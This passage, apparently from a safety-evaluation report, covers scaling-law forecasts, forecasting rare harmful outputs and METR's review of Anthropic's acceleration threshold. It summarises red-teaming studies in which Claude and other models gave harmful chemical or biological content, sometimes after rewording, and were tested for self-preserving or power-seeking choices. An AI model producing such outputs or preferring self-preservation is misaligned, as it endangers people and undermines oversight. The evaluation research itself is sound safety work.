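The negative weight matters because small models are hard to tune. Lourie and colleagues tried random hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before training. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tries too few settings will therefore tend to record losses that are too high for the smallest models, and the forecast for a large model will be too optimistic. Lourie and colleagues saw no scaling law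 when they tried only four settings at each size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

Leverage also makes errors harder to see in a residual check. In the four-run example, the fitted line moves 70% of the way towards any error in the largest run, so the residual shows only 30% of it. A better check leaves out the largest runs and predicts them from the rest, as rolling-origin tests do with later dates. Zhao and Ren recommend holding out scales in this way and repeating runs from different random starting points.

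In practice, E is unknown and hard to estimate from small runs. Lourie and colleagues fitted separate curves to independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of E varied greatly, and forecasts far beyond the data depend mostly on E.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how far apart equally good curves can be. They applied the standard fitting method to four real data sets, including the recovered Chinchilla data, and then searched for other parameter values that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute, the compute needed to reach the same loss differed between the highest and lowest of these curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set.

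Some of that spread comes from poor optimization, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the lowest achievable. Better optimization would not eliminate it, however. In a simulated data set, two curves whose fitting errors were provably within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75. These factors are large partly because loss curves flatten as they approach E, where a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in computing power. Mlodozeniec and Frei don't assign probabilities to the curves, so their range is not a confidence interval. But it shows that a developer who reports one best-fitting curve has chosen it from many that fit the data almost equally well.

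### Tests on larger models

The most direct evidence comes from forecasts of runs that the analyst left out of the fit. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) held out the 10% of Chinchilla runs that used the most computing power and predicted their losses from the rest. The Chinchilla formula had a typical error of 2.3%, and a new formula with eight adjustable parameters had an error of 0.8%. The new formula keeps the predicted loss below that of an untrained model and adds a penalty for models that are too large for their data. It also had the lowest error on the four other published sets of language-model runs that the paper tested, but an older formula did better on one of the paper's own experiments, which used small models trained on children's stories.

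An error of 2.3% in the total loss is a much larger share of the excess loss. At Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97, it amounts to 0.045, more than a quarter of the excess. A forecast that is too high by 0.045 is equivalent to assuming that the system used about a quarter of its actual computing power. The root-mean-square error that Bryant and Liu report treats forecasts that are too high and too low alike, but the direction matters for safety because overestimating the loss makes the coming system look less capable than it will be.

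Benchmark scores are closer to what evaluators want to know. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy directly from computing power with

−log Q = A/C^α,

where Q is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. They fitted the curve separately to each of twelve benchmarks and then predicted models with up to 6.7 times the largest compute in the fit. The average error was 2.0 percentage points. The largest was 5.6 points, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

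These forecasts are good, but they extrapolate only a short way. The runs used in the fit spanned a factor of 2,000 in computing power, so a further factor of 6.7 extends the range by only a quarter on a logarithmic scale. The result gives much less support to a thousandfold extrapolation.

Random variation in the large model's score also limits how accurately it can be predicted. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) used small models to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 tasks. Forecast errors tended to be larger on tasks where the large model's score varied more across the last 30 versions saved during training (correlation 0.65). If a score moves by two points from one saved version to the next, a forecast that comes within one point of the final version's score is partly lucky. The paper also found that averaging scores over several saved versions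 improved the forecasts.

A forecast for a single system therefore needs a prediction interval, which accounts for both the scatter of individual results and uncertainty about the curve. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) constructs such intervals for the benchmark scores of untested models. Its statistical model resembles an item response model. Each family of AI models, such as Llama 3, has its own hidden abilities, which increase with model size and training data. Scores on twelve benchmarks vary around the values predicted from these abilities.

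A test of whether 95% intervals have their stated coverage should hold out whole model families, since the next dangerous system may come from a family with no earlier members in the data. Cai and colleagues assume that family abilities are normally distributed. A company that discovers a much better training method could produce a family far out in the upper tail, and the interval would be too low.

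### From loss to a dangerous capability

To predict whether a system can help someone build a weapon or break into a network, evaluators need both a forecast of its loss and a second curve that relates loss to success at the dangerous task. "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" uses two such stages for ordinary benchmarks. It predicts the probability the model would assign to the correct answers, then converts this into accuracy with an S-shaped curve.

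The second curve can magnify a small error in the first. Suppose a system succeeds at a dangerous task 5% of the time when its loss is 2.00 and 50% of the time when its loss is 1.90, and its success rate follows a logistic curve in between. A forecast loss of 1.95 then implies a success rate of 19%. But if the loss forecast could be off by 2.3% in either direction, the success rate could be anywhere from 6% to 46%, even if the second curve is exactly right.

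Krajewski and colleagues found that predicting accuracy directly from training compute worked better than predicting it in two stages, because errors accumulate from one stage to the next. The direct method still assumes the shape of the curve relating accuracy to compute, and it needs results from models that already show some of the capability. In their extrapolation tests, they fitted the curve only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. For many dangerous tasks, every small model fails every time, so the evaluator has no usable scores to fit and can't predict at what size, if any, models will begin to succeed.

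Loss can predict capability well under narrow conditions. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models with the same pretraining data and the same loss have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size or architecture. This relationship no longer holds when the data changes. For example, a developer who adds many biology papers could make a model much more useful for biological weapons while barely changing its average loss. Post-training, tools and scaffolds also change what a system can do, and the Chinchilla formula has no terms for them.

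Averages can also hide how performance changes on individual tasks. When OpenAI developed GPT-4, it predicted the average result on a set of programming problems from models that used up to a thousand times less computing power. Krajewski and colleagues recount that the average followed a smooth trend, but performance on some individual problems got worse before it got better as computing power increased. A safety case may depend on a handful of tasks, any of which could behave this way.

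### Scaling relations in safety rules

Some laws use the amount of computing power used in training to decide which AI systems need closer attention. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer then has extra duties to assess and reduce risks. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Both laws rely on computing power as a proxy for capability, which lets a regulator apply the test before anyone has evaluated the system.

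The refitted Chinchilla formula illustrates how rough the proxy is. Training a model with 289 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens takes 10²⁵ operations and gives a predicted loss of 1.91. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 83 trillion tokens takes the same number of operations but gives a predicted loss of 1.96. A balanced run would reach that loss with about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth as many. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers have a reason to train them for longer than is optimal under the formula. These figures extrapolate far beyond the original data and assume a fixed training method. Better methods lower the loss at a given amount of computing power, so over time more capable systems can be trained without crossing a fixed threshold.

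The compute threshold is easier to defend as a way to choose which systems to examine than as an estimate of danger. It works that way under the AI Act, because a company can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as systemic risks.

Developers have used scaling relations to schedule tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for new evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute. The refitted formula predicts that a fourfold increase in training compute cuts excess loss by about 22% when model size and data grow in balance. The schedule is adequate only if no dangerous capability goes from undetectable to serious within one fourfold increase. Developers could establish this from successive models' results on dangerous tasks, but not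 from the loss curve.

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's performance on programming exercises is closer to a prediction of capability. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 report that knowing a model's capabilities before training could improve decisions about safety and deployment. But smaller models already had some success on these exercises.

None of these rules or forecasts is enough by itself to determine whether a company may release a system. A developer using a scaling law for that purpose would have to publish the forecast before training, include the whole range of curves that fit about equally well, and show that the method had predicted the same dangerous capability in earlier systems when extrapolating about as far. Even then, testing the trained system directly avoids both the extrapolation and the second curve. The forecast is most useful before training, when a developer can still prepare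 safeguards or decide not to start the run.

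## Forecasting rare harmful outputs

A developer also has to extrapolate even when the system stays the same and only the number of users grows. An evaluation may contain a thousand queries, while popular systems answer billions a day, so a harmful output too rare to appear in testing may still appear in use.

If n independent tests produce no failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975, and drug regulators use it to bound the risk of side effects that no trial participant had. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. A system that failed that often would produce about 300 failures in 100,000 queries. Lowering the bound to one in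 a million would take three million tests without a failure.

The bound also depends on how the tests were run. When a study reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them and how many patients they studied. If an autograder misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If the 1,000 tests are ten runs of each of 100 prompts, and runs of the same prompt always agree, the bound rises to 3%. After 1,000 independent tests with no failures, the bound is 0.3% both for a system that never fails and for one that fails once in 5,000 queries.

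### Elicitation probabilities and the Gumbel tail

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extracts more information from tests that found no failures by measuring how close each query came to causing one. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that a fresh output shows the behaviour being tested for. Queries with probabilities of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻³ will both usually pass a single test, but the second is a million times more likely to produce the behaviour. Language models assign a probability to every possible next token, so a developer can calculate the probability of a particular harmful sentence without sampling any outputs.

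Much of the risk comes from the few worst queries. The method, which Jones and colleagues developed mainly at Anthropic, therefore forecasts the top quantile, meaning the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. It first converts each probability p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score is −2.63 for a probability of 10⁻⁶, −2.22 for 10⁻⁴ and 0.37 for 50%. Converting any forecast score back gives a probability between 0 and 1.

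According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. One of them is the Gumbel distribution. If it applies to the scores, the share of queries above a high score falls exponentially:

log Pr(score > ψ) = aψ + b, with a < 0.

One query in n lies above the top quantile, so setting the left side to log(1/n) gives

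ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Every tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the top score by the same amount. Jones and colleagues estimate a and b by ordinary least squares from the ten highest scores in the evaluation, then extend the line.

The choice of the Gumbel type rests partly on an analogy with scaling laws for training. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst resembles taking more optimization steps, and optimization lowers a model's loss along a power law. The analogy is a reason to try fitting a straight line to the scores, but the fit still has to be checked against the data.

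The line can be used to forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output when each query gets one answer. Aggregate risk can be high even if every query has a low elicitation probability. For example, it is 9.5% for 100,000 queries with an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ each.

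### A worked forecast

Suppose the top quantile p is 10⁻⁶ at 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ at 1,000. Then −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 2/3. If −log p follows a straight line on log-log axes, each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by 2/3 again, giving 6.1 at 10,000 queries and 4.1 at 100,000. The forecast for p at 100,000 queries is e^−4.1, or about 1.7%.

If the second value is 10⁻⁵ instead, the factor is 5/6 and the forecast is about 0.03%.

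| Number of queries | Top quantile, first case | Top quantile, second case |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.007% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 0.13% |

So a tenfold change in one input changes the forecast about fiftyfold. If a developer set a limit of 1% at 100,000 queries, the forecast would exceed it in the first case and be well below it in the second.

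Fitting the line to ten scores instead of two points reduces the noise, but not enough to settle such a decision. Even if the tail is exactly Gumbel and the evaluator fits it by maximum likelihood, with ten scores the estimated rise per tenfold increase has a standard error of about 32% of its value. In the first case, the 1.7% forecast would have an approximate 95% interval from 0.02% to 15%.

### Tests against larger query sets

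Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and their base versions, using requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. The behaviour was producing a specific sentence containing harmful information. For each chemical or agent, they had a language model write 100,000 queries. They fitted the line to sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the worst query in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

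For comparison, they fitted a log-normal model, which treats the scores as normally distributed and estimates their mean and standard deviation from all the queries. The errors in the table are absolute differences in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Result | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, average log error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
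| Worst-query risk, share of forecasts too low | 34% | 72% |
| Behaviour frequency from 1,000 queries, average log error | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk from 1,000 queries, average log error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the real value 72% of the time, but their average log error was 1.7, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% had an average log error of at least 3.4, a factor of about 2,500. Many of these misses may not matter, because the probability of a specific sentence was generally tiny and the average absolute errors were all below 0.02. For example, mistaking 10⁻¹² for 10⁻¹⁵ would not change a safety decision.

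The direction of the Gumbel forecasts' errors is more reassuring. An unbiased method would underestimate the risk half the time, but the Gumbel forecasts do so less often and the log-normal forecasts more often.

For 10,000 deployment queries, increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the Gumbel error from 2.15 to 1.29, but the log-normal error only from 2.10 to 2.03. The simpler log-normal model did slightly better with 100 test queries, where the ten highest scores are the top tenth of the data and may not behave like a tail.

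Averaging forecasts from many evaluation sets roughly halved the Gumbel error for behaviour frequency but hardly reduced the log-normal error. About half of the Gumbel error was therefore sampling noise, which a developer with only one evaluation set cannot average out, whereas the log-normal model was wrong in much the same way each time.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 to 500 outputs per query and counted those that contained a key term for the dangerous substance. When a deployment query had an elicitation probability above 50% but no test query did, the forecast correctly exceeded 50% three times out of four. In another experiment, they varied the instructions that developers give a model and forecast how often it would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The Gumbel method had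 about half the log-normal model's error on single questions, but their errors were similar for averages over ten questions.

Jones and colleagues suggest that later work test the fit of the extreme value distribution for each forecast, model whether the evaluation set reaches the tail, and add uncertainty estimates. Their deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation. They think the method could extend to billions of queries with only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six tenfold steps, compared with about two in most of their tests. In the worked example, six steps give forecasts of 45% and 2%.

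### Why ordinary checks miss the tail

Suppose two statistical models make the same predictions for all queries except the most dangerous 1 in 100,000. One gives those queries an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the other gives them 90%. An evaluation with 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including any of them. In the other 99% of evaluations, the two models fit the data equally well, so no residual plot, posterior predictive check or leave-one-out score can distinguish them.

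Larger samples help, but proper scoring rules also have a mathematical limit. A proper scoring rule, such as the logarithmic score behind ELPD-LOO, grades probability forecasts so that the true distribution gets the best average score. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that such rules can fail to detect arbitrarily large differences in tail behaviour. Replacing a tiny fraction of a distribution with a much heavier tail can change the average score by an arbitrarily small amount while completely changing the extremes. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, show that neither giving extreme outcomes more weight nor using several scores together removes the problem.

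*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) analyses the problem with scoring forecasts only on extreme cases. If an evaluator scores forecasts only on queries that turned out to be dangerous, a model that predicts every query is dangerous will get the best score.

Allen and colleagues instead propose checking whether outcomes exceed a high cutoff as often as the model predicts (occurrence) and whether those that do exceed it by the predicted amounts (severity). Both checks are necessary because a model that halves the probability of every extreme outcome gets the severity right but the occurrence wrong. For elicitation probabilities, an evaluator could compare the number of held-out queries above a cutoff, and how far above it they lie, with the forecast. The tests of behaviour frequency by Jones and colleagues already cover much of the occurrence check.

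A good fit to common outcomes can mislead. The log-normal model's forecasts of behaviour frequency were wrong by a factor of about 10,000 on average, and became worse as the evaluation grew from 100 queries to 1,000. The model would still easily pass a posterior predictive check on its mean or standard deviation, because ordinary queries determine both.

### Diagnostics for the tail

Hydrologists and insurers have the same difficulty with floods and large claims, and usually fit a more flexible tail. They choose a cutoff and model the excess x above it with the generalized Pareto distribution:

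Pr(excess > x) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ determines how quickly large excesses become rare. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−x/σ), whose logarithm is the straight line that Jones and colleagues use. A negative ξ puts an upper limit on the scores, and a positive one makes very high scores more common than at ξ = 0.

Fixing ξ at zero strongly affects the forecast. In the first case of the worked example, tails that pass through the same two measured points give forecasts at 100,000 queries of 0.2% with ξ = −0.2 and 17% with ξ = 0.2. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) quotes a large-sample formula in which the standard error of ξ near zero is about 1/√k when k scores exceed the cutoff. With ten such scores, the standard error is 0.32, which is too large to distinguish these tails. Belzile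 and Davison recommend at least 20 or so exceedances for fitting, but reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 100.

With an evaluation of 1,000 queries, however, the 100 highest scores are again the top tenth. A low cutoff brings in ordinary queries that may bias the forecast, while a high one leaves too few scores to estimate anything well. Statisticians use several plots to look for a compromise:

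- A quantile plot sets the observed high scores against those the fitted tail predicts. To draw uncertainty bands, the analyst simulates data from the fit and refits the tail to each simulated set. Points outside the bands at the upper end are the most serious warning.
- A mean excess plot shows the average excess above each possible cutoff. Under a generalized Pareto tail with ξ below 1, it is a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ), so a Gumbel tail should give a flat line.
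- A stability plot shows the estimated shape as the cutoff moves. *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) describes the usual rule, which is to take the lowest cutoff above which the estimates stay roughly constant, allowing for their uncertainty.

An evaluator could check the forecast directly by refitting it to the top 10, 20, 50 and 100 scores. A steady drift in the results would suggest that the tail is not straight. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each fit reuses the scores from the one before. Plots of estimates against the cutoff, called stability plots, are also hard to read in small samples. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) gives simulated examples where these plots leave the cutoff in doubt, even though the correct one is known and should be fairly clear.

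Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 ways of choosing the cutoff and applied most of them to summer rainfall in Padova from 1878 to 2016. Estimates of the 100-year level, the daily total that a summer has a 1% chance of exceeding, ran from 48 to 348 millimetres. Most of that range came from methods that assume a heavy tail. Methods that fitted the generalized Pareto distribution gave 108 to 125 millimetres, though their cutoffs left from 34 to 663 observations. The data rule out the lowest estimate, since 45 daily totals exceeded 48 millimetres in those 139 summers. An AI evaluator can likewise reject a tail that predicts too few high scores within the evaluation, but cannot check the tail's predictions for scores beyond the evaluation this way.

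Posterior predictive checks can also test how well a model fits the tail of a distribution. In *Bayesian threshold selection for extremal models using measures of surprise*, Lee, Fan and Sisson (2013) fit the generalized Pareto distribution above a series of cutoffs, simulate new exceedances from each fit, and plot the p-values against the cutoff. One of their test quantities measures overall fit, and another is a high quantile, such as the largest observation. To avoid using the same data to both fit and check the model, they also compute a version of the p-value that removes the test quantity's contribution before fitting.

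Belzile and Davison found this approach noisy even on data simulated from the correct model. On the Padova rainfall data, the check based on the largest observation suggested that every cutoff was unsuitable, while the check of overall fit suggested that the lowest was acceptable. They suspect that the check of overall fit may lack the power to detect a poor fit. The largest observation is more relevant to a safety forecast, but a single value from one data set is weak evidence.

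They conclude that no method is fully satisfactory and that there is usually no "correct threshold", because most distributions change gradually from bulk to tail. A developer should therefore choose several thresholds in advance, let ξ vary, and report the whole range of forecasts with their intervals. If the range includes the safety limit, the evaluation is too small to support the claim.

### Measuring the probabilities themselves

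All of this assumes the evaluator knows each query's elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed sentence, although a system can word the same dangerous information in many ways. Counting every harmful answer requires repeated sampling, which takes a lot of computation when the answers are rare.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of samples needed by using importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. They sample answers from an altered version of the system that misbehaves more often, then weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original system was to give it than the altered one. The weighted average estimates the original system's rate of harmful answers. This method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500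 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. At that rate, 500 plain samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

Angell and colleagues first showed that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They put 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they answered once with their most likely words, so a test with one answer per request would have rated them equally safe. After 10,000 sampled answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

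Rewording a request could change the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, with no attempt to trick the system. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst paraphrase. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such jumps, but fresh samples confirmed the pattern. When sampled 100 times per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of a set of original requests and to 61% of their worst paraphrases. An evaluation with one wording per request can therefore miss most of the upper tail of these probabilities.

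Angell and colleagues also predicted the risk from unseen queries. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

They estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases, and the predictions agreed well with the other 70%. This test is much easier than the one Jones and colleagues set. The held-out set was only 2.3 times as large as the set used for the estimate, and F came directly from the observed shares, without a fitted tail. Such an estimate cannot extrapolate, because it assigns zero probability to any query worse than the worst one already seen.

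The random split made the test even easier because it put paraphrases of the same request on both sides. The chance that all 25 paraphrases of a request were held out was 0.7²⁵, or about 1 in 7,500, so nearly every held-out query had a paraphrase among the queries used for the prediction. The result shows that the method can predict new wordings of known requests. To test it on new requests, evaluators would have to hold out all the paraphrases of a request together, as Barry did with METR's task families.

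Angell and colleagues compared the probability estimates with 10,000 plain samples per query and left out queries for which those samples contained no harmful answer. Estimates far below 10⁻⁴, some as low as 10⁻¹², therefore remain largely unchecked. If the altered system rarely produces a kind of harm that the original produces, most estimates will be too low. This matters less for a Gumbel forecast because it uses only the highest probabilities, which evaluators can measure again with fresh samples.

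Grading errors are harder to avoid. If the true rate is 10⁻⁴ and an autograder wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, the recorded rate will be about 11 times the true rate, so people need to review the flagged answers. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor could not use it on a closed system without the developer's cooperation.

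## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

A developer can set a risk threshold on how quickly its AI systems are improving, as well as on what any one system can do. Anthropic has such a threshold and disclosed on 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it had met the threshold. A single evaluation can't confirm this because the claim is about a rate of change. Evaluators have to estimate the rate from a series of systems, compare it with an earlier rate, and work out why it changed.

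### The threshold and its consequences

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet the policy's threshold on automated research. One is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that the model does not seem close to being able to do this.

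The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that capabilities improve as much in one year as they would in two at the baseline rate. Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling. It compares the pace both with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

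Doubling the pace of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified this in version 3.1, after readers noticed that the earlier wording, about compressing two years of progress into one, could mean either.

Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments, and risk reports open to external review. The policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

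### How Anthropic measured its progress

Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI developed. The index applies the two-parameter logistic model described earlier to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with Epoch's public data, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

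To look for acceleration, Anthropic splits the trend in index scores at an earlier model, fits a line to each part, and divides the later slope by the earlier one:

slope ratio = b_late / b_early.

A ratio of 1 means the slope hasn't changed. Changing the index's units multiplies both slopes equally, so the ratio stays the same. The shape of the scale can affect the ratio, however. If a point near the top of the index represents a smaller improvement than a point near the bottom, steady progress will look like acceleration.

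Anthropic's risk reports combine such measurements with other evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One fault was a survey of staff on their use of AI, which had a small sample, coarse questions and a problematic framing. In the full review, METR also noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

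The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

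METR is right about the wording "less than 2", which is accurate for both 1.2 and 1.97, although only 1.97 would lead a reader to expect the threshold to be crossed soon. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, though according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

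### METR's assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on the same day as the review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, including results for unreleased models. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) notes that METR takes no payment for such work, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

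METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. The table lists METR's estimates beside Anthropic's. The two system-card figures come from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

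| Estimate | Rate of progress relative to earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August report, public version | Less than 2 |
| Anthropic's August report, private version | 1.97 (METR's calculation) |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku system card | About 1.7 |
| METR, from Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
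| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 excludes a ratio of 1 but leaves unclear whether progress has doubled. If the uncertainty is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the ratio exceeds 2 is about 40%. The interval also reflects only one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable choices gave ratios as low as 1.1, so someone who wanted to deny most of the acceleration could have chosen an analysis that supported them.

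METR's conclusion influenced opinion on the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged from the public version of the report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later, it had determined that it met the threshold, based "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models. The filing therefore doesn't contradict the Mythos 5.2 system card, in which Anthropic wrote that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

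The determination rests on the claims that progress has sped up, that AI is a substantial cause, and that the acceleration will continue. The evidence may be stronger for some of these claims than for others.

### Testing for a change in slope

The simplest model with a bend is

y = a + b₁t + (b₂ − b₁) × max(0, t − τ) + e,

where y is a system's index score, t is its date, τ is the breakpoint and e is the residual. The slope is b₁ before the breakpoint and b₂ after it.

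Suppose a company measures twelve systems at even intervals over 31 months (the length of the period from March 2024 to October 2026), with the breakpoint after 19 months. If each score scatters around the trend by two months' worth of progress at the old rate, the estimated change in slope has a standard error of about 0.26 times the old rate. An increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate is then 3.5 standard errors, which is strong evidence. If the scores scatter by four months' worth, the same increase is only 1.8 standard errors.

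These figures assume that the analyst chose the breakpoint in advance and that residuals are independent, but neither assumption is safe. An analyst who splits the graph where it seems to bend will find acceleration too often, and the residuals of successive systems from one company are no more independent here than in the time-horizon trend. A good check would fit a single straight line, simulate new scores from it with realistic correlation between successive systems, and repeat the whole analysis on each simulated data set, including the search for a breakpoint. If the simulations often produced slope ratios of at least 1.9, the claim that the slope changed would lose most of its support.

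A one-time jump can also look like a change in slope. If Anthropic moved to a much larger model once and then improved at the old rate, a line fitted to the later scores could still be steeper than one fitted to the earlier scores. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone fit this description fairly well, with a jump at Claude Mythos. The unreleased models make this explanation hard to defend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Analysts can test the two explanations by fitting a model of each and comparing their predictions for the next few models Anthropic builds.

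Epoch AI used a wider set of alternatives in its own study of whether capabilities had accelerated. It compared seven growth models, including a single line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one breakpoint, and several smooth curves. It chose between a line and a breakpoint with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes extra parameters. With 20 systems, each extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by at least 1.5 to improve the BIC. This penalty makes spurious breakpoints less likely, but BIC can't detect a change in the index itself.

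The index could change because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, as METR acknowledges. Once a model solves nearly everything in the older tests, its score depends on a few harder ones and on the models that link those tests to the rest of the scale. An error in that link would affect recent models' scores most, which could create a bend in the trend. Analysts could recompute the index, leaving out each of the newest benchmarks in turn, and see whether the slope ratio stays similar.

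They should also date all models the same way. If older models were dated by their release but unreleased ones by the end of training, which comes two months earlier, twelve months of progress would appear to have taken ten. That alone would inflate the later slope by 20%.

The ratio of 1.4 for all developers is the hardest result to reconcile with the claim of a doubling. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the early slope is too low, raising it by 36% would account for the whole difference between 1.9 and 1.4. Testing the models on tasks that no developer had seen could help decide between the explanations.

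Progress has probably sped up, since nearly all published estimates are well above 1. The chance that it has doubled is close to even, and the answer depends on which models and baseline the analyst uses.

### Crediting AI with the change

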